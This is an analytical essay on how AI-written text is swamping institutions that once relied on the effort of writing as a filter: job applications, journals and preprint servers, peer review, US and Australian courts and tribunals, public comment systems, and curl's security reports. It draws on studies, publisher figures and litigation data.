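Cover letters and papers are two of many cases. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan collects evidence up to August 2026 on 50 kinds of interaction in which AI has greatly reduced the sender's effort. His list includes recommendation letters, grant proposals, insurance claims, patent applications, requests for government records, dating messages and reports to whistleblower tip lines.

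Effort served different purposes in these cases. In a grant proposal it was partly a sign of competence, while in a dating message or a letter to a politician it mostly showed that the sender cared. An insurer has to deal with a claim however little work went into it, so the effort of filing mainly limited the number of claims. AI weakens all of these functions, but the resulting problems differ, because the insurer loses a limit on volume while the politician can no longer tell which voters care.

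Narayanan gives each piece of evidence one to three stars. Three stars mean the evidence has a named institution and a checkable number from a first-hand or nearly first-hand source. Two stars mean solid support, and one star means the evidence is thin, old or second-hand. Narayanan adds a separate warning to claims that are contested, unverified or made by someone with an interest in the matter. For example, one security company's claim that people click on AI-written phishing emails more than four times as often as on human-written ones gets two stars and a warning.

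These grades are useful but need care, because they combine reliability with importance and persuasiveness. One three-star item is the finding that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, which doesn't show that anyone received more spam, because it is only a share. Another is the study by Cui and colleagues. The collection still gives their older estimate that using AI raised callbacks by 51%, but they have revised it to 44% and no longer consider the callback results robust. Because Narayanan set out to document the pattern, the list shows how widespread it is but not how often institutions coped without trouble.

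At a Californian cybersecurity firm, AI cut the time needed to write a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. Narayanan quotes the economist Judd Kessler as saying that tailoring a cover letter has become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator". Applicants now gain little by tailoring a letter, though they may look careless if they don't.

Grant reviewers may also be losing a useful clue to quality. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health between 2021 and 2025. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more signs of AI were more similar to work that the agencies had recently funded. AI may not have caused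 the whole difference, because researchers with conventional ideas may be more willing to use it. Reviewers still have less basis for choosing between proposals when all of them are well written and resemble recently funded work.

### Who the old filter kept out

Effort was often an unfair filter. In Spence's theory a signal costs less for able people, but writing is also easier for native speakers, people with spare time and people who can pay for help. Suppose a strong applicant writes in her third language, so each unit of effort costs her 2.5. Meeting the original requirement of 5 units would cost her 12.5 for a prize worth 10, so she wouldn't apply. A weak applicant with a paid coach might cut the cost to 1.5 a unit, meet the requirement for 7.5 and get in.

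An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, makes a similar point about books before printing. A scribe needed a year to copy a book, so its existence suggested that somebody had thought it worth making. But the cost also shut out people without a patron, and only people who knew Latin could read most of the books. The scarcity of books reflected wealth and education as well as merit, and cheap printing let many more people write and read.

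Some evidence from hiring supports this objection. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which software that mainly corrected jobseekers' spelling and grammar helped them find work without making employers less satisfied, as one would expect if employers had been overlooking good workers because of their poor English.

On Freelancer.com, however, employers seem to have been looking for attention to the job rather than good English. Galdin and Silbert separated signs that a worker had engaged with the particular job from general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for engagement with the job, but they found no clear sign that employers would pay more for the general qualities. The signal that AI weakened there was mostly about attention, though it was probably still not entirely fair,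 since reading a job post carefully takes longer in a second language.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI harms signals most when people write to persuade in a crowded market, and can help when they write to inform. A worker facing less competition might use it to explain what kind of job would suit them, which helps both the worker and the employer. There is still little evidence for this benefit. In another study that Cui and colleagues cite, employers who had AI help with writing job ads posted more jobs but made no more matches.

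If readers stop trusting effort, whatever replaces it may be less fair. According to the O'Reilly essay, people will rely more on reputation and personal connections, so that papers get read only if they come from Harvard and code gets accepted only from familiar contributors. There are early signs of this on Freelancer.com, where employers began to give more weight to past work just as more newcomers were applying. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never been hired on the platform sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards.

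## Scientific publishing as the best-measured case

Journals and preprint servers count their submissions and record their decisions, so the figures on overload are much better for science than for hiring or fiction. According to company reports that Achim cites, the publisher Elsevier received 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Springer Nature announced in *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026) that its submissions had grown by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of published papers grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the 20th century.

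RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) records Erik Engstrom, the chief executive of Elsevier's parent company, telling investors that submissions had again risen by more than 20% in the first half of 2026. He said they used to grow in the high single digits, and he expects growth to settle in the low double digits. His reasons for the rise included more researchers, more research funding and tools that make researchers more productive. He also thought that worries about research integrity might be driving authors towards well-known publishers. That would move papers between publishers without increasing the total.

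Publishers also count a paper again each time its author sends it to another journal. Suppose authors keep submitting every paper until a journal accepts it. If journals accept a quarter of submissions, they receive four for each paper they publish. If they start accepting only a fifth, they receive five, so submissions rise by 25% even though nobody has written more papers. Part of the growth in publishers' submission counts may therefore come from the same papers being resubmitted more often, though each resubmission still takes up an editor's time.

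The figures from arXiv mostly avoid this problem, because authors normally post a paper there only once. Annual submissions rose by 14.3% in 2025, from 248,823 to 284,486, and grew much faster in 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and about 40% a year from 2024 to 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In October arXiv began to cap each author's submissions, but the monthly total still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

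A much smaller server for engineering papers, engrXiv (2025), posted nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640 the year before. Its staff attribute part of the rise to greater visibility and the rest to AI-generated spam. They say that around the middle of 2025, AI tools became able to write engineering papers coherent enough to pass a casual glance.

### A shortage of reviewers that began earlier

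While submissions rose, editors found it harder to recruit reviewers. On one major submission system, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to industry data in Achim's paper. An editor who needs two reviewers must now send about nine invitations instead of five.

This decline began well before ChatGPT. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI has since added work to a system that was already short of reviewers.

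A falling acceptance rate also doesn't mean that researchers are doing less reviewing. Editors on the same submission system more than doubled the number of invitations they sent. If they sent exactly twice as many, the number of accepted invitations would have changed by a factor of

2 × 22 ÷ 43 ≈ 1.02.

Researchers therefore seem to have agreed to at least as many reviews as before. Reviewing capacity held roughly steady or grew a little while the amount of reviewing needed grew faster, as the argument's second premise predicts.

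### Whether AI caused the rise

Following the same researchers over time is the best way to find out whether AI makes them write more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To build a detector, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that looked machine-assisted, then compared that author's output with that of similar researchers who showed no sign of using AI. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

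Output rose by 36.2% among AI users on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The smallest increase was 23.7%, for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3%, for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. AI probably saves the most time for people who write in a second language.

Part of this effect may come from the method, because the team can detect AI use only when an author posts a paper. A researcher who has an unusually busy year for unrelated reasons gives the detector more chances to flag a paper, and then looks like someone whom AI made more productive. Researchers also choose whether to use AI, and the ambitious ones may have started first. Other errors make the effect look smaller. The detector checks only abstracts and misses heavily edited text, so some AI users end up in the comparison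 group. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The increase remained when they tried other detectors and thresholds, but its exact size is uncertain. The estimate also reflects models from early 2024 and before, which were far weaker than today's.

The team also examined whether complex writing still indicates good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and counted a preprint from 2023 or later as successful if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

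Editors who give more attention to papers with sophisticated prose will therefore often choose badly, just as employers on Freelancer.com could no longer learn much from a tailored proposal. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss that makes them sound better, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

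### Inside one journal

Studies of published papers leave out the submissions that editors had to reject. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) includes them, because the researchers were working for the management journal *Organization Science*, which gave them its full records. They ran Pangram's commercial AI-text detector on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. A check of 230 full manuscripts found abstracts to be a fair guide to the whole paper on average, though not in every case.

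The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The team calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although it includes ChatGPT's first year, so the full rise may be larger. The number of papers with little or no sign of AI fell, but the number with clear signs of it rose by more.

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the growth, but this doesn't follow from those figures alone. Suppose a journal receives 100 human-written papers a month and grows to 142 for reasons unrelated to AI, while half of all authors start writing with AI. It now receives 71 papers of each kind. Human-written papers have fallen by 29 and AI-written ones account for the whole increase, even though AI caused none of it.

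A comparison between business schools gives better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a list of prestigious journals, and some schools responded by publishing more in them. The team matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more at the schools that had responded to the ranking, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. Nearly all of the difference came from papers with signs of AI. General growth in the field should have affected both groups. The difference is smaller and less certain without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the team warns that its measure of incentives is rough. Still, the comparison suggests that AI adds the most papers where universities reward people for the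 number they publish.

Papers that relied heavily on AI did badly. These are the results for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

About a tenth of the papers in the last row seem to have been awaiting a decision, but leaving them out only raises the 3.2% to 3.5%. The team thinks editors were judging quality and rarely recognised the papers as AI-written.

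Editors have more weak papers to reject, but AI may not have made these papers worse. When the team compared papers by the same author, heavier use of AI no longer had a statistically significant link to the decision. Researchers whose papers would have been weak anyway may rely on AI more, or too few authors may have submitted several papers for the comparison to detect an effect.

The study's claim that writing has got worse is less convincing than its figures on editors' decisions. The claim rests mainly on a readability formula that penalises long words and sentences, and AI-heavy abstracts score very badly on it. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same formula and found that human authors whose writing scored worse were more likely to get published.

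*Organization Science* coped by increasing its deputy editors from six to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60, so the average editor's load stayed level or fell. Nearly all the papers it publishes still show little sign of AI. The journal is a counterexample to the second premise, since its capacity rose at least as fast as its submissions. But the new editors are volunteers, some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, and the team writes that "the humans are getting tired." One well-known journal can also double its editors more easily than all journals can at once, because journals recruit from the same group of researchers.

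### Papers turned away and reviews written by AI

Computational biologist Stephen Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, quotes a letter from a journal that returned his team's paper without peer review. The editors wrote that submissions had risen dramatically in recent months and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had himself reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months, and says he is turning down more requests than ever. His team had already posted the paper on bioRxiv, so other scientists could still read it, but it lost a chance to be independently checked. This single case doesn't show how often journals now return papers for lack of reviewers.

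Other papers get a review that no person wrote. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Pangram's analysis of the public papers and reviews at ICLR (the 2026 conference, according to Naito). Pangram classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half. It found that 9% of the papers consisted mostly of AI text, so reviewers seem to have had AI write whole texts more often than authors did. Pangram sells AI detectors and benefits from the publicity, but its detector has a low false-positive rate on older web pages, so error is unlikely to explain most of the 21%.

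AI reviews may concentrate on the wrong things, though they aren't necessarily bad. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some use of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript at the journal, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI text dealt more with theory and less with data. A language model can judge a theoretical argument from the manuscript alone, but problems with data often don't appear in the text.

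The team found no sign that AI reviews changed the editors' decisions, and suspects that editors disregard them. If so, the published papers are safer than the 21% at ICLR might suggest, but a paper with one AI review among its three may in practice have only two reviewers. Editors also aren't always free to ignore such reviews. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor describes asking a journal's chief editor about reviews that looked AI-written. The chief editor said to treat them as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked a box declaring AI use. The guest editor resigned, and the paper's author had to wait longer for a decision.

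Invented references show how little checking some papers receive. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that AI had probably made up. Submissions to NeurIPS had risen by 75% in two years. A reviewer can usually check in a minute whether a cited paper exists, so reviewers who missed these references may well have skipped harder checks too.

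But a made-up reference doesn't prove that a paper's main result is false or that reviewers have become less careful. Most reviewers never looked up every reference, and they had little reason to when authors had almost always at least seen the title of a paper they cited. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave in such clear evidence of unchecked AI text, but experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale.

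A made-up experiment is harder to catch than a made-up reference. *Flooded Zones Part 1* reports that Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never performed. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv and one of Kusumegi's co-authors, says moderators often can't recognise AI slop by reading the abstract or even skimming the full text.

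### Sound methods, false findings

Many surplus papers will contain no invented material. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* predicts that political scientists will be able to produce hundreds of papers a year each, and that these will be methodologically sound but mostly not very interesting. Such papers could still fill the literature with errors if authors choose which results to write up.

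Public health datasets show how this could happen. A large national survey may record hundreds of foods, chemicals and habits along with dozens of diseases. An author can pick one possible cause and one disease, run a standard analysis and put the result into a standard article. With 200 possible causes and 50 diseases, there are

200 × 50 = 10,000 possible papers.

By the usual standard of statistical significance, about 5% of pairs with no real connection will appear to have one. If none of the 10,000 pairs had a real connection, about 500 would still appear to. Authors who wrote up only those would publish about 500 false findings, all with real data, correct arithmetic and genuine references. A reviewer who saw one of them could not tell that its authors had tested 9,999 other pairs.

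People produced papers like this before AI, but each one took them days or weeks. AI can run all 10,000 analyses and draft the articles in much less time. Editors could partly remedy this by requiring authors to find the same connection in a second, independent dataset. Only about 25 of the 500 false findings would pass by chance. Editors wouldn't have to judge each paper more closely, but many health questions have no second dataset of the same quality.

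### Whether science suffers or only its journals

Most of this evidence concerns the workload of editors and reviewers. Damage to science itself would mean that people act on false results, good work goes unread or appears late, or researchers can no longer find what they need in the literature.

False results can affect patients. Naito recounts that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial of the drug hydroxychloroquine because of a paper whose data nobody could verify. The journal later retracted the paper. That was a single paper from before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that volume makes such cases more common. None of the studies of AI and publishing discussed here identifies a mass-produced paper that changed how doctors treat people.

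One reason may be that the large publishers still reject most of what they receive. Elsevier published over 795,000 articles in 2025, according to RELX's *Corporate Responsibility*, or about 19% of its submissions that year. Springer Nature published about 17% of its submissions. In the first half of 2026, Elsevier's published articles grew by only 7%, which Engstrom called in line with the long-term average. Springer Nature's grew by about 13%, and the company estimates in *Strong H1 performance led by momentum in Research. 2026 outlook updated* (2026) that the whole market grew by about 8%. That growth is faster than in the 20th century but far slower than the growth in submissions, so the increase has so far affected editors much more than readers.

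Whether this filter protects good work depends on what the extra submissions contain. If submissions grow by 20% a year and published articles by 7%, the share that a publisher accepts falls by about 11% a year:

1.07 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.89.

Engstrom presents Elsevier's falling share as deliberate selectivity. Selectivity would do no harm if all the extra papers were poor and editors could recognise them. If many of them are as good as earlier papers, journals are turning away work they would once have published. The publishers' totals can't show which is happening.

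Rejected papers may also appear elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers that *Organization Science* had turned down and could not trace most of them. They found 1.9% of the papers with AI scores above 70% in another journal, compared with 0.8% of the papers with scores below 15%. None of the papers with scores above 70% had appeared in a selective journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, so the difference may be due to chance.

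Specialists can ignore journals they don't trust, so papers in those journals would have little reach even if there were many of them. This is harder for people who write systematic reviews, because they try to gather every study on a medical question and must assess each one before leaving it out. It is also risky in mathematics, where a new proof may depend on dozens of earlier results. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at the University of Oxford, warns in a statement quoted under *Flooded Zones Part 1* that wrong results are likely to spread as people build on them.

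*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) concludes that the effect on research as a whole is still limited. But its measures include the frequency of words that AI favours, the variety of vocabulary and the density of scientific terms, none of which can show whether a paper's findings are true. The evidence on language is also mixed. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found a sharp shift in the final year towards more complex vocabulary and simpler sentence structure. The change was greatest among scholars in countries where English isn't the native language. Lin and colleagues think AI helps these scholars publish in English, but may make papers harder for the public to follow.

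### What researchers gain

The tools that burden reviewers also clearly benefit authors. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and slightly less well known. AI seems to have helped researchers deal with a large literature by finding a wider range of work, whereas people had feared it would direct everyone to the same famous papers.

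AI's benefit for people who write in a second language is less clear once their papers reach a journal. At *Organization Science*, teams working entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than teams with at least one member in those countries, after adjusting for readability and AI use. Using AI did not narrow this gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, heavier AI use was associated with more rejections only for teams with a member in the main English-speaking countries.

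Authors can still gain from AI even if it doesn't improve their chances with any one paper. Suppose a researcher submits five papers a year and each has a 10% chance of acceptance. She can expect to publish one every two years. If AI lets her submit nine papers with the same chance, she can expect to publish nearly one a year. This may correct an old unfairness, but editors now have nine papers to assess instead of five. Every other researcher has the same reason to submit more, and none of them has to do the extra reviewing.

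Some of the additional papers contain real discoveries. Avasthi (2026) argues that scientists who work with AI can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. In her view, arXiv's cap limits how much science enters the record to what its volunteer moderators have time for. The new proofs in mathematics and the paper drafts that agents wrote at Purdue support her point that some fast, AI-assisted work is sound.

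Authors also do some of the checking. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. This leaves fewer errors for reviewers to find, but reviewers can't see which authors checked. Nobody has yet estimated what share of the extra papers would survive a careful review, so it is unclear whether the overload mainly hides good research or mainly wastes time on bad research.

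## Courts, agencies and software projects that must answer what they receive

Judges have less freedom to ignore what they receive than readers, who can close a web page, or editors, who can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers. US federal courts cannot simply decline to hear cases, as Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, so every lawsuit has to end in a ruling, a settlement or a withdrawal. A US agency that proposes a rule must consider the relevant comments it receives and reply to the significant ones. Software maintainers, who look after a program and decide what goes into it, usually have no legal duty to answer anybody. But if they ignore a true report of a security flaw, attackers may use the flaw against everyone who runs the program.

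An institution with a duty to respond can't lower verification pressure in the easiest way, by looking at fewer items. It has to find more time, spend less time on each item or let people wait. Responding also takes longer than checking. A judge who can see at once that a claim is hopeless still has to explain why in writing, and a programmer who confirms a flaw still has to repair it.

A judge has to hear each party but can restrict how much each one files. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026).

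### More lawsuits without lawyers

Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, two economics PhD students, counted federal civil suits in which at least one side had no lawyer, leaving out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. These suits averaged 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all suits had stayed near 11% for two decades and reached 16.8% in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If "2026" also refers to the government's fiscal year, which starts in October, that figure covers seven or eight months and implies 44,000 to 50,000 for the full year. The number is still rising, but probably more slowly than in 2025, when it rose 32%.

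Nearly all the growth comes from plaintiffs, not defendants. It is concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran Pangram's detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and found AI text in 1% of those from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The extra self-represented suits made up about 7% of all suits in 2025, so there were enough complaints with AI text to account for them, although lawyers filed some of those complaints.

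The average self-represented case used to produce 16.9 docket entries (the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a court records) in its first 180 days. By the spring of 2025 it produced 23.3, a rise of 38%. Because the number of these cases had also nearly doubled, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also produced 23% more entries each, so lawyers seem to be writing more too.

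Even so, the cases do not take longer. Shah and Levy found that about the same share ended within 180 days as in 2015 to 2019, while the number of self-represented cases closed that quickly rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. This counts against the argument's third premise, that institutions work worse once volume exceeds capacity, unless the courts had capacity to spare. They may have had some, because the extra suits added only about 8% to a total of roughly 216,000 a year.

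Judges may also be spending less time on each case, and Shah and Levy didn't measure the quality of the rulings. The 180-day figure doesn't cover what happens to cases filed in 2025 that take longer. If delays appear, they could grow quickly, because queues lengthen sharply as courts near capacity, and federal courts have little ability to expand. Congress last substantially increased the number of district judges in 1990, and current guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI.

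Some courts face much faster growth than the average. In Colorado, a senior magistrate judge expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). He attributes the increase to a surge in petitions from immigration detainees as well as to AI-assisted suits, so AI would account for only part of it.

### More claims or worse claims

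Lowering the cost of suing could bring in many hopeless cases, or reasonable ones from people who could never afford a lawyer. Outcomes help to show which is happening. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and the share lost outright fell from 19% to 13%. Self-represented parties won less than 1% in both periods. On this evidence, there are far more claims, but they are not much worse on average.

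In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looks at AI-written complaints separately and reaches a gloomier result. He scored 12,842 self-represented complaints, mostly about civil rights and other federal statutes, for signs of AI drafting and flagged those above a threshold set using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among later complaints written without a court's standard form, about 13.9% more were flagged than the pre-ChatGPT baseline would predict. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others and came more often from people suing for the first time. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

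Both findings can be true. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, they raise the overall rate by only

0.139 × 7.5 ≈ 1 percentage point.

AI may not have weakened those cases either, because the method detects people who submit a chatbot's text nearly unedited, and they may have had the weakest claims or the least help to begin with. But the extra citations gave them no visible advantage, which suggests that a complaint can look more professional without being more likely to succeed.

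Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects both to blaming AI for the increase and to calling litigants a burden. It points to rising household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and cannot pay for a defence, and to federal agencies' cuts to their own enforcement in 2025, which left people to bring cases for themselves. Self-represented filings had also grown by 42% between 2008 and 2012, without AI.

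The debt explanation fits poorly with the growth among plaintiffs, because people sued over debts are defendants, whose number fell slightly. The retreat of federal agencies may explain part of the jump in 2025 but not the one in 2024. Another objection in the response is that AI detectors may not work on legal text. Pangram may miss some AI-written text, but it flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain the rise. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, since everyone got access to it at the same time.

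The objection to the word "burden" is harder to dismiss, because quick settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If those settlements were worth anything, some 500 more cases a quarter now end with the plaintiff getting something, and that takes extra work from the court. Nobody has measured what the settlements paid. In *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy told MLex that more people are getting into court but that it is unclear whether they are getting more justice.

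State and local courts handle over 90% of American lawsuits, and their rules are simpler than those of federal courts, so AI may have a larger effect there. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes Stanford research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

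### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist, and some lawyers and litigants cite them in filings without checking. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. It contained 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). Later counts come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

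| Date of count | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total tripled in less than ten months of 2026, but the daily pace has hardly changed since the start of that year. The steady pace may mean the problem has stopped growing, but it may also reflect the courts' summer break or the time Charlotin needs to find and enter decisions. The database cannot include fabrications that nobody noticed, and Charlotin warns, in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that it does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

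The known cases are a tiny part of what courts handle. The 1,492 American ones built up over more than three years, while the federal courts alone receive around 250,000 civil suits a year. But each known case wastes more time than an ordinary weak argument, because somebody has to search for a decision that doesn't exist and the judge then has to hold a separate inquiry into blame and penalties. Judges complained to Bloomberg Government that this distracts them from the merits of the case.

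Wholly invented decisions are easy to expose, but real decisions that a party has misdescribed take longer because someone has to read them. Charlotin lists a British immigration case from November 2025 in which a lawyer relied on one invented decision and misrepresented four real ones.

### A tribunal that fell behind

The best evidence of delay comes from Australia's Fair Work Commission, which decides disputes between employers and workers. It received 44,039 claims in the ten months to April 2026, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. At that pace, the full year's total would be about 20% above the previous year's record of 44,075. The commission expected its total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years.

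The Fair Work Commission's service got worse. Figures it compiled early in the year show that it processed 57% of new claims within three working days, against a target of 90% (Fair Work Commission, 2026). It was also taking longer to approve workplace agreements between employers and their staff. These agreements have little to do with dismissal claims, so the increase in filings was delaying people who had not contributed to it.

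In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, the commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, describes using ChatGPT to prepare an unfair dismissal claim and a witness statement in under ten minutes. ChatGPT made up parts of the story and suggested how much compensation to expect. Hatcher accepts that dismissed workers learn from AI about a remedy they may not have known existed, but he thinks it also gives false hope to people with weak cases.

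The commission's own research, which Shannon and Rothfield (2026) summarise in *Drowning in dismissal claims*, suggests that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and related cases use AI to prepare their claims. This doesn't mean AI caused that share of the work. If the workload has grown by 70%, the added part makes up

0.7 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 41%

of the present total. AI users could account for all of it only if hardly any of them would have applied without AI, which seems unlikely. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) lists other pressures too, including more people without lawyers and a tight budget. So AI probably explains a good part of the growth, and the tribunal had limited means to absorb any growth at all.

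Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% increase in its workload, and there are similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*. In Australia's Federal Court, the number of self-represented proceedings that went to judges rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but the court's figures don't link the rise to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

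### Comments to agencies and letters to lawmakers

Public comment systems broke down well before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign paid for by the broadband industry sent more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal, mostly under the names of people who had never agreed to it. A 19-year-old student opposed to repeal used simple automated software to send 7.7 million under made-up names.

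The fake comments had no clear effect on the decision. Those on the two sides were roughly equal in number, and the commission repealed the rules that December, as its majority had proposed in May. An agency has to answer significant arguments, not count votes, so a million copies of the same comment need little more attention than one. The fakes mainly made the comments less useful as evidence of what people thought.

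AI weakens this protection by giving every comment its own wording. Lawmakers' offices also have trouble recognising AI-written text. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on six political issues to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the rest. The legislators' reply rate was lower for the GPT-3 emails by under two percentage points.

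GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, so the gap would probably be smaller now. But the experiment measured replies, and an office may reply politely to a letter it gives no weight. Each legislator also received only four or five emails on average, far too few to overload anyone. The experiment is evidence that a well-written letter no longer shows that a voter took the trouble to write it, but it provides little evidence about what a flood of letters would do.

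In 2025 Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 emails opposing new rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered tools for advocacy campaigns, and that some of the supposed senders told the regulator's staff they had not written them. The regulator's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The emails could have affected a vote that close, but the board had also heard from other opponents, so the result doesn't show that the emails had an effect.

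In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Schneier objects to lobbyists who use AI to pass off letters as the views of many individuals, but not to citizens who use it to help write their own. The letters could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the people whose names are on them. An agency could do this for a few hundred randomly chosen letters, because it needs to know only what share of a campaign is false.

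### False reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, the programmer Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 20 to 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and almost all other devices that go online. He works on it full time, but most of the seven people on its security team do not. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 reports of real flaws.

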